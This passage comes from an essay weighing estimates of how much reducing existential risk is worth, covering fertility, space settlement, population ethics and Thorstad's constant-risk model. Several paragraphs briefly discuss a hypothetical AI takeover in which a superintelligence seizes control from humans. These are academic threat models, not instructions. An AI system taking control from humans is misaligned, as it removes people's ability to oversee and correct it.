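Geruso and Spears also cite simulations in which a high-fertility group takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. This is a good reason not to expect the Amish to prevent a decline. It does little to undermine the claim that humanity will have a large future, since seven centuries is less than a thousandth of the million years in Newberry's Earth scenario. But some group would still have to maintain its high birth rate and keep its children in the group for those seven centuries, and they know of no evidence that one will.

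Others expect technology to make children cheaper and easier to raise. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies, rising incomes and much shorter working hours have already done so, and fertility fell throughout. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, argue that the evidence points to shifting priorities as well as costs, because adults now have more ways to live a meaningful life without children. Cheaper childcare would do little to change those priorities.

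Fertility treatment has a different limit. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, compared women in rich countries with those born twenty years earlier and found that rising childlessness explained only 38% of the fall in births, with the rest due to mothers having fewer children. In 12 of 31 countries, mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children, so the population would eventually shrink even if every childless woman had as many children as the average mother.

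Policies to raise fertility have a poor record too. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, distinguish the births recorded in a given year from the number of children women have over their lifetimes. Government incentives can raise yearly births substantially, largely by changing when people have children, without much effect on lifetime fertility. In their 2023 chapter, they counted 27 countries with reliable records where lifetime fertility had fallen below 1.9, and in none of them had it risen above two again. This is strong evidence about the coming decades, but the records cover only women born since 1950, so they provide little evidence about the next thousand years.

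Digital minds would avoid this problem, since their number does not depend on how many children people want. Geruso and Spears accept that minds outside human bodies might one day account for most of the lives that matter, but they doubt that anyone should be confident of this happening within 300 years, before the supply of scientists and engineers shrinks. Yet even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the digital Earth scenario adds 10¹⁵ lives to the expected value, ten times the biological Earth estimate.

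Even a full recovery to replacement fertility would not justify the space rows, because it would only keep the population level. Growing from eight billion people to the Solar System's 20 quintillion takes 31 doublings, or about 2,200 years at 1% a year. That is a short time by astronomical standards, but people would have to keep choosing large families throughout. Thorstad makes the more general point that someone can reject the pessimistic projections without believing that humanity will fill every place it reaches.

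### Limits on settlement

The case for settling other stars rests largely on the absence of known obstacles. Newberry notes that the Voyager probes have already left the Solar System and that nuclear propulsion could reach a few percent of the speed of light. A trip to the nearest star would take more than 70,000 years at Voyager's speed and about 85 years at 5% of the speed of light. Keeping people alive for 85 years and building a self-sufficient settlement at the end would be much harder than launching a probe, and nobody has come close to doing it.

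Doubts of this kind lower the probability assigned to a scenario. Someone who thinks interstellar settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible should divide the contribution of the Milky Way rows by a thousand, which reduces 10³² to 10²⁹. If interstellar settlement is impossible, none of the galactic rows contribute anything, but the Solar System could still support up to 10³⁰ lives.

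The expansion of the universe limits settlement beyond the Milky Way to about 20 billion galaxies, a figure Newberry takes from Ord, because more distant galaxies are receding too fast for any spacecraft to reach. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2013 paper that standard physics permits intergalactic travel, though Newberry gives such theoretical work less weight than the Voyager flights. He assumes four billion galaxies and gets about 10⁴⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁴ digital ones. Greaves and MacAskill leave these estimates out of their table.

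Other civilisations complicate the estimates in two ways. If they already occupy part of the space, or get there before us, humanity's share is smaller than the table assumes. If they would settle the same stars after our extinction, then extinction costs fewer lives than the table implies, at least for someone who values their lives as highly as ours. Let L be the number of lives in the region, T how long it stays habitable, q the probability that another civilisation would eventually fill it in our place, and d how much later it would arrive:

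**lives lost to extinction = L × [(1 − q) + q × d/T]**

The Milky Way row gives 10³⁶ lives over 2.5 trillion years. If others were certain to arrive a billion years later than we would, our extinction would lose one part in 2,500 of those lives, or 4 × 10³², because the galaxy would lose only a billion years of use. Bostrom compares delay with risk in the same way in *Astronomical Waste*. But if the probability of their arrival is 90%, the expected loss is a tenth of the total, or 10³⁵ lives. To reduce the expected loss to a thousandth of the total, we would have to be at least 99.9% sure that somebody else would come.

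Astronomers have found no sign of such a civilisation, which suggests that they are rare, far away or not yet travelling. Even a distant civilisation might replace us, because if our descendants could cross between galaxies, others could do the same and reach ours. In that case, we are most replaceable in the larger settlement scenarios. If interstellar travel is impossible for everyone, nobody will replace us, and the Earth-bound estimate of 10¹⁴ lives stands. Ord co-wrote a 2021 paper on how a search for intergalactic civilisations should affect estimates of human survival and travel speed.

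The replacement could also come from Earth. Greaves and MacAskill describe catastrophes in which an artificial superintelligence takes control from humans and settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals. Its workforce might consist almost entirely of AI systems, which Greaves and MacAskill think could have moral status. Such a future might contain as many lives as a human one, so it would be a mistake to multiply the probability of an AI takeover by 10³⁶ lives lost. The harm from a takeover would depend on how well those lives went.

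## Whose lives are counted and what they are worth

Averting a microdoom saves 8,000 expected lives if we count only people alive today, and more than 100 million if we also count everyone who would live in a long future confined to Earth. Two people who agree completely about the risk can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten thousand in their estimates of the lives saved.

### People alive today, in years of life

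Counting lives treats a death at 80 as the same loss as a death at five, so years of life are a finer measure. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, put the average age of the world's population at 38 and life expectancy at 70.5, so each person would lose about 32.5 years on average if extinction came tomorrow. For eight billion people, that is 260 billion years, or 260,000 per microdoom. The subtraction is crude, because people who have reached 38 will, on average, live past 70.5. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a median age of just over 30 and a life expectancy of 73, and rounds the difference to 40 years, which gives 320,000 years per microdoom.

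Preventing a small child's death from malaria saves more years than this, around fifty. A microdoom therefore looks slightly worse relative to malaria nets when measured in years rather than lives. It is worth $26 million to $32 million at $100 per healthy year, compared with $40 million at $5,000 per life.

These figures assume the catastrophe would happen now. If it happened later, people alive today would lose fewer years of life, because some would already have died of other causes and the rest would have fewer years left. Suppose everyone lived to exactly 70 and ages were evenly spread. If extinction happened today, people would lose 35 years each on average, or 280,000 years per microdoom. In 35 years, half of today's population would be dead and the survivors would have half as many years left on average, so the loss would be a quarter as large, at 70,000 years per microdoom.

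Longer lives would raise the figure. Bostrom considers a future in which AI leads to rejuvenation medicine and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, and a microdoom would be worth 11 million life-years. Even a 10% chance of this would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 176.

Under the same assumption, delaying advanced AI could mean losing many lives. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce risk by roughly 7,800 microdooms, or 0.78 percentage points, to save as many present lives as it lost. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching such a system immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the discussion of *Optimal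 Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament".

### Lewis's estimate

Lewis also estimated the cost of gaining these life-years. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly, which is 100 microdooms a year. Following Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he assumed that $1 billion a year would remove about 1% of that risk. Using probability distributions for the inputs, he estimated a reduction of about 1.3 microdooms a year and a gain of 330,000 life-years for the 7.6 billion people then alive.

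The resulting cost per life-year ranges from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives only about $3,000, probably because cases in which the money achieves very little greatly raise the mean cost. The $3,000 figure is the right one for a donor who wants the most life-years per dollar. Both figures are far above the $100 benchmark, and Lewis concludes that risk reduction is probably not the best buy for someone who cares only about existing people, though it compares well with marginal healthcare spending in rich countries.

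Lewis's result depends more on his inputs than on his ethics. A reader commenting on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. On those assumptions, $1 billion averts 1,000 microdooms, compared with 1.3 in Lewis's estimate, and saves present lives at $125 each. Neither Lewis nor the commenter measured how much risk $1 billion removes.

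### The next few generations

Many people care about their grandchildren but feel little obligation towards people living in the year one million. Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examines what she calls the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. It values everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally and gives no weight to anyone who lives later. Duffy, then in her early twenties, expected any grandchildren of hers to be born in about 40 years and live for 80, which gives the lower bound of 120 years. The upper bound of 180 years is based on great-great-grandchildren born in a century and living for 80 years.

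Duffy modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. They differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, how badly they could backfire, and how much risk they remove if they succeed. Four appear below with two comparisons.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
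|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | | | | 19 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | | | | 73 or 1,132 |

Her threshold is about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or $6.7 million per microdoom. At that rate, risk reduction is ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. She chose a tenfold margin because she considers smaller differences between such rough estimates uninformative. The break-even point is a tenth of her threshold, or about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion. Lewis's project, at 0.013 basis points per $1 billion, is well below even the break-even point.

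Dividing Duffy's results by the risk removed gives 1.2 to 1.3 million healthy years per microdoom. This is about a millionth of the total years eight billion people would live over 150 years, and roughly five times the figure for present people alone.

The two values for hens come from different estimates of how much welfare a hen is capable of. With the higher value, cage-free campaigns beat every risk project that Duffy considers plausible. She counts animals when valuing these campaigns but not when valuing the prevention of a catastrophe.

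### Total and person-affecting views

The largest numbers come from a rule philosophers call the total view. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, define the value of a state of affairs on this view as the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it, past, present and future. An extra happy life therefore adds as much value as the same amount of happiness for someone who already exists. On a person-affecting view, creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, so extinction is bad for the people it kills but not for those who would otherwise have been born later.

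Person-affecting views differ in which people they count. Presentism gives moral weight only to people who exist at the time of the decision, so a presentist should prefer spending on this year's risk to spending the same amount on an equal risk ten years from now. Necessitarianism gives weight to everyone who will exist whatever we choose. It implies that planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is wrong, which presentism does not. But a reader of Lewis's post objected that almost any action changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so few particular people in the distant future would exist whatever we chose. For necessitarianism to still imply that planting the bomb is wrong, it has to give weight to whoever exists in a future person's place, rather than to that particular person.

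Someone unsure between the total view and presentism can weight each by their credence in it and add the results, an approach Greaves and Ord call expected moral value. Both views care equally about present people, so only the future term needs a weight, *c*, the credence in the total view:

**value of a microdoom = 8,000 + *c* × future lives saved in expectation**

The table gives the credence at which future people contribute as much to this sum as present ones.

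| Expected future lives | Future lives per microdoom | Credence in the total view that doubles the value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 30,000 | 27% |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | 1 in 125 million |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 125 trillion |

Whether future people count makes a moderate difference under Geruso and Spears's figure of 30 billion future births. But if the figure is 10²⁴, someone who is 99.9999% sure that future people don't count must still act almost exactly as though they did.

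Greaves and Ord call this effect overpowering. In one of their examples, the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by ten microdooms. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at seven billion people per century, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Expected moral value then favours the sacrifice if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of the credence in person-affecting views. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that some readers will take such results as a reason to reject expected moral value altogether.

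Those readers could instead follow whichever theory they find most plausible, but someone who gives that theory only 10% credence might then choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse. They could also question the formula's common scale, which assumes that a year of life for an existing person is worth the same on both views. That assumption is natural, but other scales are possible. One alternative rescales each theory so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. A larger future then no longer gives the total view more influence, but the weights can depend on which options are being compared. Greaves and Ord find that overpowering still happens under some versions of this approach but not others.

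A theory other than the total view could also overpower the rest. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that the total view is not the only one whose stakes grow without limit. On asymmetric views, misery counts against a future but happiness does not count in its favor. If one in a million of 10²⁴ lives were miserable, 10¹⁸ lives would count against survival on an asymmetric view. With equal credence in both views, the total view would still easily outweigh the asymmetric one, unless misery were common or deserved far more weight than happiness.

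For large futures, a blended figure is the total view's answer multiplied by one's credence in that view, which nobody knows how to measure. Anyone publishing an estimate would do better to give separate figures for present people, the next few generations and everyone.

### How good the lives are

The total view adds up wellbeing, so each future life must be weighted by its wellbeing. If a good present-day life counts as one and a life with no net value as zero, 100 million future lives at 0.2 each are worth 20 million good ones. Critical-level views set a threshold above zero, and on these views adding a life below it makes the world worse. With a threshold of 0.3, the same 100 million lives would count as minus 10 million, and averting the microdoom would do harm.

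One critic of Lewis's estimate doubted that the average life-year is good even now. Lewis replied that in the World Values Survey published in 2014, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy or very happy, though the survey left out many poorer countries. The critic answered that people may have evolved to overrate their lives.

The same critic argued that counting animals could reverse the sign of the whole estimate, since farmed and wild animals vastly outnumber people and may mostly have bad lives. Lewis replied that human land use probably reduces the number of wild animals, so someone who thinks wild lives are bad should regard human extinction as a disaster if wildlife would carry on for another hundred million years without people. He conceded that such estimates are fragile, even about whether the effect is good or bad.

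Suppose future lives will be good. They could still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays, writes the value of the future as a product:

**value = chance of surviving × share of the best feasible value achieved if we survive**

He calls the second term flourishing. He puts survival at close to 80% and flourishing at close to 10%. Removing all the risk would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising flourishing from 10% to 11% is worth 80,000 microdooms.

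MacAskill's 10% is a share of the best feasible future. An expected total of 10²⁴ lives already allows for futures in which humanity uses only part of what is available, so multiplying it by 10% would count that shortfall twice. The total does still need a multiplier for the quality of those lives.

He also argues that the futures saved by averting a catastrophe are probably worse than average, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated. If saved worlds achieve 5% of the best feasible value, each microdoom is worth half as much as the formula implies.

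The factor of 36 depends heavily on setting flourishing at 10%. Someone who thinks that a prosperous, peaceful version of today's world would be nearly as good as anything possible might set it at 90%. Removing the risk would then add 18% of the best feasible value, and perfecting the future would add only 8%.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises a model from a later essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. The model multiplies together many factors between zero and one, and it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. With hundreds of factors, the average future might also achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the best feasible value, which would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival. MacAskill makes the much weaker claim that the two are comparable in importance. His simpler two-term formula can include bad futures, because he counts risks of astronomical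 suffering under flourishing. But if the average future were worse than nothing, averting a microdoom would make things worse.

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view, since nobody has shown how to raise flourishing by even one percentage point. A contributor to the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* replies that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked just as intractable a decade ago, before research and new organisations changed that. The comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it covers only two fields that grew and leaves out any that never became tractable.

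### Catastrophes with survivors or successors

Counting the lives lost is enough for extinction. Other catastrophes require a comparison of two futures:

**loss = (lives × quality without the catastrophe) − (lives × quality after it)**

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only present lives count, the first war accounts for nearly all the harm. On the total view, killing the last 1% is far worse than killing the first 99%, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

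Suppose a project lowers the chance of the 99% war by one in a million, and the survivors of that war would have a 10% chance of never recovering. In expectation, the project saves 7,920 present lives, almost as many as averting a microdoom of extinction. If averting a microdoom saves 100 million future lives, the project saves only about 10 million. Such disasters are also more likely than extinction, and one reader of Lewis's post suggested that preventing them as a side effect could make risk reduction ten times as valuable for people now alive.

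A permanent dictatorship reverses the pattern, because nearly all of the loss could come from future lives being worse rather than fewer.

An AI takeover could replace humanity with a great many AI successors. If it killed everyone, each microdoom would still mean 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, whatever replaced them. On the total view, good lives among the successors offset part of the loss. Suppose humanity would have had 10²⁴ descendants, and the AI systems create as many minds, with lives 90% as good. The loss per microdoom is then 10¹⁷ lives instead of 10¹⁸. If there is only a 50% chance that they are conscious, the expected loss is 5.5 × 10¹⁷. If they are conscious and suffer, the takeover is worse than extinction.

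The number of successors may be a poor guide to their total welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings with a far greater capacity for welfare than any human. A digital mind might have this capacity because its experiences were much more intense, or because it ran so fast that it had many more of them per hour. One survey question was what share of all digital welfare would come from minds with over a thousand times the human capacity. A billion such minds could have more welfare, or suffer more, than a trillion people could.

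## How later risks change the value of surviving this century

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century gives humanity a chance to survive the next century, but it doesn't remove later dangers. If every future century carries a one-in-five risk of such a catastrophe, humanity would last only a few hundred years on average, however many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Most of the lives in a million-year future would then never begin, even if this century went well.

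Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out the effect with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value happens after an extinction. If humanity gets through the present century, it gains *v* for this century, (1 − *r*)*v* in expectation for the next, (1 − *r*)²*v* for the one after that, and so on:

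**v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r**

At a risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life: this one, plus four more in expectation. At 0.1%, it is worth a thousand. An action that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount δ adds δ to the chance of receiving that whole sum, so:

**gain from cutting this century's risk by δ = δv/r**

Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time, so each century contains 10¹² life-years. Averting one microdoom then adds 5 million life-years if later risk is 20% per century, and a billion if it is 0.1%. If humanity faced no later risk and lasted a million years, it would have 10¹⁶ life-years ahead of it, and averting one microdoom would add 10 billion.

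A constant 20% risk therefore divides the usual figure by 2,000, leaving 5 million life-years. That is still fifteen to twenty times the 260,000 to 320,000 that averting a microdoom saves among people now alive. At $100 per life-year, the 5 million are worth $500 million.

With a high risk in every century, the duration of each settlement scenario has almost no effect on the expected number of future lives. When Thorstad applies a 20% risk per century, the Earth-bound estimate falls from 10¹⁴ lives to 4 × 10¹⁰, and the Solar System estimate falls from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁹. Both results are four times the number of lives in a single century. The Solar System estimate is generous because he assumes that the Solar System is full from the start.

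Later risks also increase the share of the value that comes from the near future. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, summarise the standard argument with 10¹⁶ expected future lives, of which 10⁸ fall in the next hundred years. (The second figure is less than one year's births at present rates. Roughly 10¹⁰ would be closer, but the share is tiny either way.) With a constant 20% risk per century, a fifth of the value of surviving this century comes from this century, and only 11% comes from more than a thousand years ahead.

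### Why a higher risk can lower the value of reducing it

The value of a relative reduction in this century's risk does not depend on the starting risk. An action that removes a fraction *f* of the risk lowers it by δ = *fr*, so the gain is *fv*. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk adds only one century in expectation.

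In this model, a fixed relative cut in risk is worth the same at every level of risk, and a fixed absolute cut is worth less as the risk rises. Thorstad concludes that people who stress how high existential risk is may be arguing against their own cause. He acknowledges that a high risk may be easier to reduce. For example, averting a microdoom means removing one part in 200,000 of a 20% risk, but one part in 1,000 of a 0.1% risk.

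Improvements that last are worth more. If an action lowers the risk by δ in every century, the gain is:

**δv / [r(r − δ)] ≈ δv/r²** when δ is small

The extra division by *r* appears because the improvement helps in every century humanity reaches, and the expected number of those is about 1/*r*. At a 20% risk per century, averting a microdoom in every century adds 25 million life-years, five times as much as averting one in this century alone. Even large, permanent improvements have limited value if they leave a substantial risk in place. Cutting the risk from 20% to 2% in every century, forever, adds 45 centuries of life, which is less than 0.5% of a million years.

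### Bostrom's example with continuing risk

In Bostrom's 2013 example, reducing existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that Earth holds a billion people at a time, or 10⁹ lives per century. If the reduction affects only this century and the risk is 20% in every century, the same reduction is worth 50 lives (10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2).

Bostrom's answer is correct for a fall in total risk, but as Thorstad points out, a fall that large requires a very low risk in every century if the danger continues. A billion years is ten million centuries, so with a constant risk *r* per century, humanity's chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁸ gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. The 2023 working paper, which Thorstad listed as forthcoming in the journal *Ethics*, gives 1.6 in a million, which would make the chance of survival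 about eleven times 10⁻⁸. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both figures are far below the usual estimates of the risk this century.

Keeping the risk that low would depend mostly on later generations, and Thorstad gives reasons why they might not do it. If the present generation runs a 10% risk and the goal is an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would have to make sacrifices for safety that would mostly benefit its successors, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless.

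### The biosecurity estimate

The correction also changes a published cost-effectiveness estimate. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank had suggested that such measures would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed they would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

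Their cost per life-year is C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century, L the life-years lost in one, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They estimated N in three ways:

- **An expert survey.** At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.
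- **Laboratory research.** This estimate starts from the chance that work on dangerous pathogens sets off a pandemic, by accident or misuse, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 becomes an existential catastrophe.
- **Past wars and terrorist attacks.** In the historical record, deaths follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Extended far beyond the data, the pattern for terrorism gives each attack a chance of (5 billion)⁻⁰·⁵, or 1.4 in 100,000, of killing more than five billion people. With one attack a year, and extinction following a tenth of those that large, the risk is 1.4 in 10,000 per century.

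The third method produces the lowest cost when applied to the terrorism figure. With 10¹⁶ life-years at stake, the cost is $250 billion ÷ (0.00014 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or about $18 per life-year.

Thorstad keeps every input except L. The programme removes 1% of a 1.4-in-10,000 risk, which is 1.4 microdooms. Background risk is the existential risk that the programme would leave unchanged, including the risk from nuclear war and AI. If total risk is 20% per century and the reduction lasts forever, the programme adds about 35 million life-years, at a cost of $7,100 each. If it lowers the risk only in this century, it adds 7 million, at about $36,000 each.

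| Source of the risk estimate | Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | 20% total risk, permanent cut | 20% total risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million |
| Wars and attacks | 50 to 140 in a million | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 |

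Thorstad's own table starts the survey range at 0.5%, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.05%. His highest costs in that row, $200 and $1,000, are therefore a tenth of the ones above, and correcting the error strengthens his case.

The last column fits the programme better, because the $250 billion pays for only one century of protection. The permanent version counts that cost once, although later generations would have to keep paying for protection. If they did, the expected bill at a 20% risk would be five times as large, and the cost would return to $36,000 per life-year.

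No figure in that column meets the $100 benchmark for donations, so on these numbers a donor would do better with malaria nets. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that rich countries usually consider health spending reasonable if it costs less than $100,000 per healthy year. The $36,000 figure is well below that, so a government could justify the programme.

The cost per life-year depends heavily on the 20% figure. If total risk were 1% per century, humanity could expect to survive for about 100 centuries. With a permanent cut in risk, the programme would improve the chance of gaining another 100 centuries in each of those, which gives the 10,000 centuries that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Under the best-case estimate based on wars and attacks, a permanent cut would therefore cost $18 per life-year, the same as the original estimate. A cut in this century alone would cost $1,800 per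 life-year.

*r* works as a discount rate. A 20% risk per century reduces the value of future life by about 0.22% a year, because people may not be there to live it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tested a steeper discount of 1% a year, and got a cost of $110,000 to $310,000 per life-year from the war and terrorism data. *High risk, low reward* points out that someone who is pessimistic about humanity's chances can give the far future less weight without claiming that future people matter less.

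### If the danger is temporary

All of these corrections hold the risk constant forever, but many people who think it is high now expect it to fall. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be fairly safe if it survives until it does.

If the danger lasts for *m* centuries after this one, the long future is worth only (1 − *r*)ᵐ as much, because that is the chance of surviving them. The table uses Ord's risk of one in six for *r* and an assumed 10¹⁶ life-years in the safe period.

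| Further centuries of danger | Chance of surviving them | Life-years gained per microdoom averted now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 billion |
| 2 | 69% | 6.9 billion |
| 19 | 3.1% | 320 million |
| 50 | 0.01% | 7 million |
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | 6 million |

If another 19 dangerous centuries follow this one, only about 3% of the long future's value remains. The final column stops falling at 6 million because averting a catastrophe now also preserves some life during the dangerous period, whatever happens later.

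*High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this coming weekend but can otherwise expect a long life. That person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, survival would be practically hopeless, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

The risk must also fall to about one in 10,000 per century for humanity to last another 10,000 centuries on average. In the paper's calculations, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. If it falls only to 1%, still a twentyfold improvement, the same action is worth 1.6 centuries.

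### Would the danger end?

Humans survived for about 200,000 years before they had nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, so a risk as high as one in six per century must be recent. Because it began recently, it might also end. Thorstad replies that the risk rose because technology became more powerful, and that technology will keep getting more powerful. Anyone who predicts a safer future has to explain how humanity will learn to manage inventions more dangerous than today's.

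Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate how much unity might help. A country with 5% of the world's population already bears a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so merging every country into one would strengthen the incentive to prevent it by at most a factor of twenty. Cutting the risk from 20% to one in 10,000 would mean reducing it by a factor of 2,000. The comparison is rough, because stronger incentives don't translate directly into lower risk, but it shows how much the other virtues would have to contribute.

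Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential risk and growth* proposes an economic mechanism that Thorstad ranks among the best arguments for the hypothesis. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk is proportional to Cᵋ/Hᵝ, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of a safety sector, and ε and β set how strongly each output affects risk. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety. If ε isn't much larger than β, and the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people grow richer, risk may rise for some centuries and then fall exponentially towards zero.

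Thorstad's main objection is that the dangers most pessimists fear, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids could be used to push one towards Earth. And actual societies don't allocate resources optimally, because each country would prefer the others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

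A contributor to the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, suspects but had not checked that the model's results come mostly from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast. If so, the model shows what would follow if safety research were that effective, but other evidence is needed to expect that it would be. Greaves and Tarsney also doubt that faster growth would make people safer overall, because it would bring advanced AI sooner, perhaps before the governments and companies that control it had acquired better values.

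Settling other planets would protect against hazards that strike only one of them. But Ord estimates natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and total existential risk at one in six, so eliminating natural risk would hardly change the total. Colonists on Mars might not escape an engineered disease carried by a spacecraft, or a hostile AI system that had already taken over Earth. Living around many stars would offer better protection, since a threat could take years to travel between them. But settlement on that scale is many thousands of years away, far too late to make the dangerous period short.

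*High risk, low reward* sets the argument from AI aside in a footnote, as too large a subject for one paper. This is a serious gap, because AI is a major reason pessimists consider the present so dangerous. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, argues that either superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is impossible or humanity will go through the transition to it once, so the danger does not recur every century. If humanity survives, a well-intentioned superintelligence with control of the whole world might then suppress all the other risks.

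The single-transition argument is fairly persuasive about AI itself, though people might postpone the transition for centuries, or find that each new generation of systems brings a new danger. But even if the argument is right, ending the risk from AI would not by itself give humanity a very long future. Suppose AI accounts for ten percentage points of a one-in-six risk per century, and that this part disappears after this century. Humanity would then face a risk of about 7% per century and survive for about fifteen centuries on average, compared with six at the full one-in-six risk. To get a future of 10,000 centuries, the AI would have to permanently suppress nearly all the other risks. Whoever controlled a system that powerful could also use it to impose a permanent dictatorship.

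None of these arguments makes a short time of perils look likely, and Thorstad calls the ones he examines inconclusive. His critics reply that it doesn't have to be likely. If averting a microdoom is worth 5 million life-years under a constant 20% risk and 10 billion if the danger ends with this century, a credence of one in 2,000 in the safer future roughly doubles the expected value.

Thorstad concedes, in an online exchange, that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis produces astronomical value on many assumptions. A future of a million years on Earth is an exception, because that chance then contributes only 10,000 life-years per microdoom (a millionth of 10 billion), far below the 5 million from the constant-risk case. With 10²⁴ future lives of a hundred years each, it contributes 10¹⁴ life-years per microdoom.

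Thorstad describes his strategy as "shedding zeroes". He doesn't expect any single objection to defeat the case for reducing existential risk, but thinks several moderate corrections could each remove a few orders of magnitude from its value. For an Earth-bound future, the starting estimate is 10 billion life-years per microdoom. A 1% credence in the hypothesis divides this by 100, and 19 extra centuries of danger divide it by about 30 more. That leaves about 3 million life-years, which is less than the constant-risk model provides anyway.

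Starting from 10²⁴ lives, the same two corrections leave 3 × 10¹⁶ life-years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, another online reply, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Thorstad would have to reduce that number by more than forty orders of magnitude, which corrections of this size can't do. He would need to argue either that such a future is almost impossible or that people shouldn't act on such tiny probabilities.

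### Averaging over different levels of risk

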